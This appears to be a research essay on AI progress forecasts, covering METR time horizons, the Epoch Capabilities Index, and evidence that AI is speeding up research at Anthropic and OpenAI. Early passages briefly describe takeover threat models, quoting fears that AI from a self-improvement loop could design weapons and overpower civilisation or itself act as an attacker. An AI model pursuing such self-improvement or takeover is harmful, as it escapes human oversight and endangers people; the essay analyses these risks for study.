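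A poor grasp of the physical world would hold back robots and laboratory science, but it would matter much less to AI research, which happens on computers. Companies may already be filling some of the gaps. For example, a language model that writes proofs for a rule-based program to check is close to the kind of hybrid that Marcus recommends. So even if he is right that language models alone are not enough, progress need not be slow. Nobody knows when researchers will develop the missing abilities or how many new ideas they will need, so this argument supports a wide range of dates better than a late one.

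### Whether rapid change has to wait for adoption

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: that AI will soon automate and speed up AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then transform the world very fast. Slow adoption by hospitals and call centres is mainly evidence against the last claim and has much less bearing on what happens inside an AI company.

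People with short timelines reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that an AI company can go through all four stages by itself. It can invent the method, build the tool, give it to its own staff and reorganise their work without a hospital's consent or a clinical trial. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, where a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with the normal-technology view, where researchers make progress by learning from how people use their products.

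Zvi Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would use it to build better AI, and would soon have AI that could do all digital work. He treats the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, as a separate milestone that could come before most people notice any effect on their jobs. Ajeya Cotra of METR expressed a similar fear in remarks quoted by Mother Jones. She expects that AI that has been through such a feedback loop could develop new weapons very quickly and easily overpower human civilisation.

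The critique *AI is not normal technology* adds that even if AI's effects are slow at first, it would still not be continuous with past technologies. Electricity could not do research to improve itself, as AI might, so its history may be a poor guide to AI's effects after the early years.

Narayanan doubts that even AI companies can easily escape the human bottleneck. In a September 2026 note about Anthropic's data on automated research, he argued that handing tasks to AI is different from making faster progress. He expects AI to take over every task that people understand well enough to specify. He thinks people will still do the essential but hard-to-describe work between those tasks, and that this will limit the pace. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone relies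 on similar models and their ideas become more alike.

The other rejoinder is that an AI needs more than intelligence to act in the world. An AI that designs a weapon still needs materials, equipment and someone or something to build it, and an AI that wants money or influence needs access to accounts, machines or people. Society can restrict that access. Narayanan thinks a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI behaved well, and he would rather prevent it than rely on making such AI safe. Even Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, who expects recursive self-improvement soon, sees limits other than intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he thinks that outside mathematics AI was held back by a lack of specialised knowledge and context rather than of raw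 intelligence, and much of that knowledge and context is inside the organisations that would have to adopt AI.

This rejoinder is stronger for benefits than for harms. Curing a disease requires the cooperation of patients, doctors and regulators, but attackers can break into a computer network without anyone's permission. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt AI, so their case for safety depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on making society resilient. They also think rivals can match the best models within months, which would give defenders tools about as good as the attackers'. But if automated research let one company's AI pull far ahead of everyone else's, defenders would have nothing comparable, and the AI itself might be the attacker.

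Narayanan writes that people can stay in control without approving every task, as long as they are involved at enough points in the research, but he concedes that "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) could break this balance. He would rather have governments regulate full RSI than limit computing power or try to define superintelligence. He also welcomed OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous RSI is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

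## Do task-length and benchmark trends measure general ability?

Most forecasts that superhuman AI will arrive soon extrapolate trends in the length of tasks AI can complete and in its benchmark scores. Sceptics accept that both have risen steeply but think they mainly reflect skill at well-defined problems in programming and mathematics. Knowing how researchers construct these measures helps in judging who is right.

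### How METR measures a time horizon

METR describes an AI's ability by how long the same work takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data to a new format, using rules worked out from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

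METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them doing the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed. Each AI then attempted every task about eight times, and METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure.

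AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer. METR therefore fits a falling S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve, to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. A model with a 16-hour 50% horizon would then have an 80% chance of completing a task of about three hours and a 12% chance of completing one that takes a person a working month.

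The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. In the March 2025 fit, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached 110 minutes.

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an AI can work unattended. The two differ because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

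### Faster growth and a shortage of hard tasks

The trend has become steeper. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Some of that speed came from the revision, since the old tasks gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same periods. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

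The estimates for the newest models are much less certain than the trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR could say only that the horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. The table's most recent figure, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, comes from a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) cites in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

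| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (reported November 2026) | About a working week | |

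The intervals widened because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, one more success or failure can move the model's estimate by hours. In May, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

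On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's attempt to fix this. They added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, though they only estimated how long the longer tasks would take humans. Faisal reports that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

The time horizon must double 3.4 times to grow from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours. That takes about 14 months at four months per doubling and 24 months at seven. Counting from March 2026, AI would have even odds of completing month-long software tasks in about May 2027 or March 2028. These dates also depend on the starting horizon. At four months per doubling, the wait is 17 months if the true horizon was 8.5 hours and 6 months if it was 55 hours. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months also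 gives mid-2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended the slower trend and got a central estimate of mid-2029.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI can master these benchmarks without reaching AGI, the fast pace is temporary, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. The post considered a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 most likely, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) so quickly. The November figure shows no slowdown yet, so it now matters more whether AI can master the benchmarks without reaching AGI.

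### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks without timing anybody. A simple average would not work, because few models have taken all the same tests and the hard tests of 2023 are easy now. Epoch AI instead estimates how able each model is and how hard each test is at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions:

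chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the known results. Suppose one model has taken only an easy test, another only a hard test, and a third both. The third model's scores show how much harder the hard test is, so we can compare the other two models.

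The scale's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 that month, five points above the previous best. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. In September, Epoch AI had estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, and the new record was above that trend.

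The ECI agrees well with time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a gain of fourteen points a year would mean the horizon doubles about every four months. But the agreement is only modest evidence of general ability, because both measures favour tasks that a computer can mark.

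Epoch AI found the same limitation when it checked whether progress had sped up. Progress had accelerated on the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, and models trained to reason at length before answering were improving two to three times as fast as others. Progress had not accelerated on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts, and no outside tools, to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem. Companies have not concentrated their training on that kind of test, which may explain the difference. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

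*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody has shown that ten ECI points, or one doubling of a horizon, is always the same amount of improvement. One degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same amount of warming wherever it occurs. A straight line on the ECI could be a curve on another scale that ranked every model in the same order. This undermines claims that AI is improving "exponentially" or "hitting a wall". It affects a forecast of when AI will finish a particular month-long project less, since that event doesn't depend on the scale.

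### How much reliability matters

Few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time, but METR reports no 99% horizon because measuring one would take a great many very short tasks. If the curve from the earlier example held up to 99% reliability, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 95% reliable on half-hour tasks and 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes.

Kwa and colleagues used 558 attempts by human professionals at the longer tasks, and only 286 succeeded. A 50% success rate is therefore better than it sounds, at least for a person doing an unfamiliar task from written instructions.

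The failures also follow a pattern. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. An employer who can learn which tasks are in the first group can already depend on the AI for them. Retrying the tasks it always fails wastes money.

Horizons at 50% and 80% grew at nearly the same rate in the original data, which suggests that higher reliability comes later but follows the same trend. In early 2026, readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to a slower pace, and suspected that noise had inflated the newest 50% readings. Claude Mythos Preview mostly removed that worry, because Naam puts its 80% horizon at four hours, a quarter of its 16-hour horizon at 50% and in line with the usual ratio. From there, reaching a working month at 80% takes 5.4 doublings,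 or nearly two years at four months each. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore adds about eight months.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can therefore learn "almost nothing" from the results about whether AI will replace office workers. The tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that are hard to undo, and the human completion times come from a small and unrepresentative sample.

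METR had raised much of this itself. It scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a limited budget. Second Thoughts points out in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that the average was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved on them just as fast as on the tidier ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in fields such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen, though the horizons were very different and the data weaker. These results are evidence against the idea that only coding is improving, but nearly all the tests still had answers that a program could mark.

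The human completion times are a weakness, but they affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timed workers were consistently fast or slow, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possibility the analysis did not test.

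The timed workers were also new to each project. When METR tested real repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A task that METR rates at one hour may therefore take only 3 to 12 minutes for someone who knows the project.

Familiarity with the work helps explain the gap Naam finds between benchmarks and real tasks. He calculates that AI is 80% reliable on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. If a company's researchers work 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's contractors, familiarity accounts for much of the gap, and the messiness of real tasks and other differences would have to explain the remaining factor of roughly two to eight.

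Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if the horizon on real work also doubled every four months, it would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. The gap would matter far more if the horizon on real work were growing more slowly, as Naam says it is.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help, which allows a rough check. The lower half of the table applies METR's formula to those success rates, treating tasks in the two ranges as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

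| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon on real work doubled about every five months at a 50% success rate, not much slower than on METR's tasks, but hardly moved at an 80% success rate. Both sides can find support in these data. The 80% figures are shaky because they extend a curve drawn through two points well beyond the tasks measured, but they are consistent with Naam's more detailed analysis.

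One explanation is that some failures are unrelated to a task's length. A researcher may ask for something impossible or leave out a crucial fact, or a tool may break. If 15% of tasks fail for such reasons, an agent needs a 94% success rate on the rest to reach 80% overall, and the 80% horizon stays short however capable the agent is. Naam adjusted his figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools and still found slow growth. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

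Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

### Famous proofs and easy questions

The best evidence that AI's ability extends beyond routine tasks comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample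 was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the most difficult problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The same month, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five experts accepted the proof but said it did not properly credit earlier human work (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026, *Proof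 by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was proved and two major problems in optimisation were solved. Sophie Huiberts calls these the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). One solution is an efficient method for linear programming whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the input has. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

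These results make it hard to argue that AI only rearranges what people already know. They can't be placed on METR's scale, though, because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes the people who complete it, and nobody had solved these problems. Measured by the years mathematicians spent trying, the problems are far longer than the week-long software tasks that GPT-6 Astra can complete. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, so a model can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail. We also don't know the models' success rate, because we don't know how many other problems they attempted.

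Humanity's First Exam (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some AI model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated attempt and every slightly altered version of a question, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

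The fall to 86% is not especially alarming on its own. People also make random slips, and anyone who slips on 3% of questions will get five in a row right only 86% of the time. Choosing questions because models had failed them also biases the exam against AI. Still, systems of the generation that settled famous conjectures sometimes misread a simple picture. This shows that high ability in one field doesn't guarantee a minimum level in the others, which matters because most jobs need a range of abilities.

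METR's November tasks tested judgement more directly. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was unsurprised by the results, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work. A single round of testing shows that judgement lags behind coding, but not whether it is improving more slowly.

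### What measurement would decide it

METR's "expenditure horizon" is a promising alternative to pass-or-fail tests. It is the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 each, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found real gains of 1% and 1.5%, but newer models might do much better. The measure counts partial progress and includes the cost of experiments, but the trial still used a task whose results are easy to verify.

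A more decisive test would use projects that take people weeks and have no answer key, such as choosing a research direction and defending the choice. People and AI would get the same background information, METR would time the people instead of estimating how long the work takes them, and experts would grade the results without knowing who produced them. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether judgement improves as fast as coding does.

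OpenAI's monthly figures could provide an earlier answer if the company keeps publishing them and the mix of tasks stays similar. In October 2026, agents were 80% reliable on tasks of about 16 minutes. By October 2027, that length should reach about two hours if real work follows METR's trend of doubling every four months, or about 25 minutes if it continues at the pace implied by OpenAI's figures since March.

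## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 depend heavily on METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller speedup. Staff at both companies give AI a lot of work, so the disagreement is about how much sooner this produces better models.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

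The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November after eleven weeks inside the company. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

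Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access to internal information. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the company's training methods had become, data on computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff and read internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive and excluded some topics from the interviews.

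METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies the old one was about 15.

Some of the highest scores belong to models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it launched Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

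| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's figure, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The overall judgement also draws on evidence that METR cannot publish. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how much faster Anthropic is improving its models at broader work.

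The result surprised people who had thought hard about the question. METR's staff had considered a large speedup unlikely, because research tends to have diminishing returns and progress depends on ever more computing power. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of those who worked on the project now accept a speedup factor of about 2. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

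### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speedup, but calls the guess substantially uncertain. It reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes. Anthropic's computing power kept growing, but it had also been growing before October 2025, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. New hires, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about METR's findings, Luisa Rodriguez says these causes cannot explain why it has lasted so long. METR does think that causes other than AI played a large part in the speedup in late 2025.

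The timing also fits, since the scores began rising faster at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Early in 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision. One researcher said the company was finding very promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

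AI still helps mostly as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

The AI Futures Project's figure of about 1.7 for AI alone follows from METR's two estimates. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate, and AI gets the credit for 80% of that excess:

speedup from AI alone = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

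Splitting the speedup multiplicatively instead gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, so the choice of method makes little difference. The inputs matter much more. If AI's share stays at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.24 to 2.6. If AI accounts for only half of the speedup, 1.9 becomes 1.45.

These figures compare AI's help now with its help before October 2025, when it was already speeding up research. If that earlier speedup was 10%, AI now makes research about 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI.

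### Other explanations for the faster progress

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos had a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. According to Rodriguez, Ord thinks that after allowing for this jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump.

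Another objection is that coding agents may not have caused Anthropic's speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

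This explanation is plausible, since Epoch AI also links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before its models' scores began rising faster, so the explanation holds only if the company scaled up reinforcement learning much later. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but outsiders cannot check whether the data support that conclusion.

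The lower figure of 1.4, for models from all developers, is consistent with the idea that Anthropic was catching up. METR suggests that the figure may also be lower because rivals tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but his partial check on public data convinced him of it.

METR lists reasons it might be wrong in either direction. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The AECI favours tasks that are easy to verify. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

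But METR may also have underestimated the speedup. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and automating more of the research could raise them further. The AECI has sometimes understated real-world gains. For example, AI's scores on mathematics tests have not been rising much faster, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

If Ord's 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.3. That is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected, and it would justify much less alarm than 1.7. The public evidence cannot rule out either figure. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the test scores, and that they were just the part of the analysis Anthropic let it publish.

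### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, and acknowledges that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

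Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

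That is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a weaker one to hide a summary figure such as the yearly gain in efficiency. Rivals already know from METR's headline that faster progress is possible, and they would not learn how to achieve it from one more number.

The answer also mattered to Anthropic, which had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator was 1.97.

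METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded the public document understated the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since acknowledged, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold.

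There is little sign that Anthropic pushed METR towards a high number. A company about to sell shares might like investors to hear that its progress has doubled, but Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower, and the finding also put it under pressure to take expensive precautions.

Bot Mutiny reports some smaller concerns about the process. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR noted that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions.

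### OpenAI's smaller speedup

The main evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI's research acceleration report of 18 November 2026. According to the report, the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. By September, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. But Mother Jones reported that OpenAI's overall rate of progress had risen only a little.

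An agent's success rate can double without making researchers much faster. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours alone. She can instead spend an hour explaining it to an agent and checking the result, but she must do the task herself if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, using the agent takes her 3.3 hours on average, which is slower than working alone. At 46%, it takes 2.6 hours, making her about 1.15 times as fast. At 80%, it would take 1.6 hours, making her nearly twice as fast.

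The one-hour overhead is invented, and a sensible researcher would give agents the tasks they are most likely to complete successfully. But the example shows how OpenAI's agents could be very busy yet produce only a small speedup, and how that speedup could grow quickly if the agents become more reliable.

The two companies' results may also conflict less than they seem to. If OpenAI's scores were already rising faster from 2024, its current pace will look like a smaller increase over its past pace than Anthropic's does. The companies may also have measured progress differently. A large difference in how much AI actually helps them would be harder to explain, because their best public models are about equally capable.

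### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

One of OpenAI's measures did speed up sharply. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen and calculate its loss, also called log-perplexity:

loss = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the right token. OpenAI's newest models have losses below 0.8, which correspond to typical probabilities of at least 45%.

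In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results, which OpenAI had measured on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the old pace and about six months at the new one. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further cut in loss needs a larger increase in computing power than the last.

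The ratio is so large partly because the earlier pace was slow. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. If the loss had been falling twice as fast before 2026, the same recent data would give a ratio of 3.5.

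OpenAI's progress could also have a simple explanation that involves little help from AI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research and spare computing power in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

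In a footnote reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. It adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

Some of the break may also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for this change, the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the earlier trend look too flat. The change could not by itself have produced the fall in 2026.

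Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A company's progress can therefore speed up a lot in pretraining but only a little overall, as OpenAI's seems to have done.

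### Why uplift is hard to measure

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI helps individual workers. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. With AI, they took 19% longer. They had expected to take 24% less time, and experts had forecast 38–39% less, according to a page about METR by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Even after the trial, the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

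The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown finding is out of date. But the programmers misjudged their own speed, which is still a reason to be careful with self-reports.

In a follow-up trial that METR (2026) described in February, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were leaving out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR was probably also missing some of the most active users. It therefore thought its estimated speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 was likely too low.

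Leaving out tasks that AI speeds up lowers the estimate. For example, if a developer has ten one-hour tasks and AI halves the time for five of them, the true speedup is 10 / 7.5, or 1.33. If the developer keeps three of those five out of the trial, METR measures 7 / 6, or 1.17. As AI improves, developers will want to leave out more tasks, which will make trials of this kind less informative.

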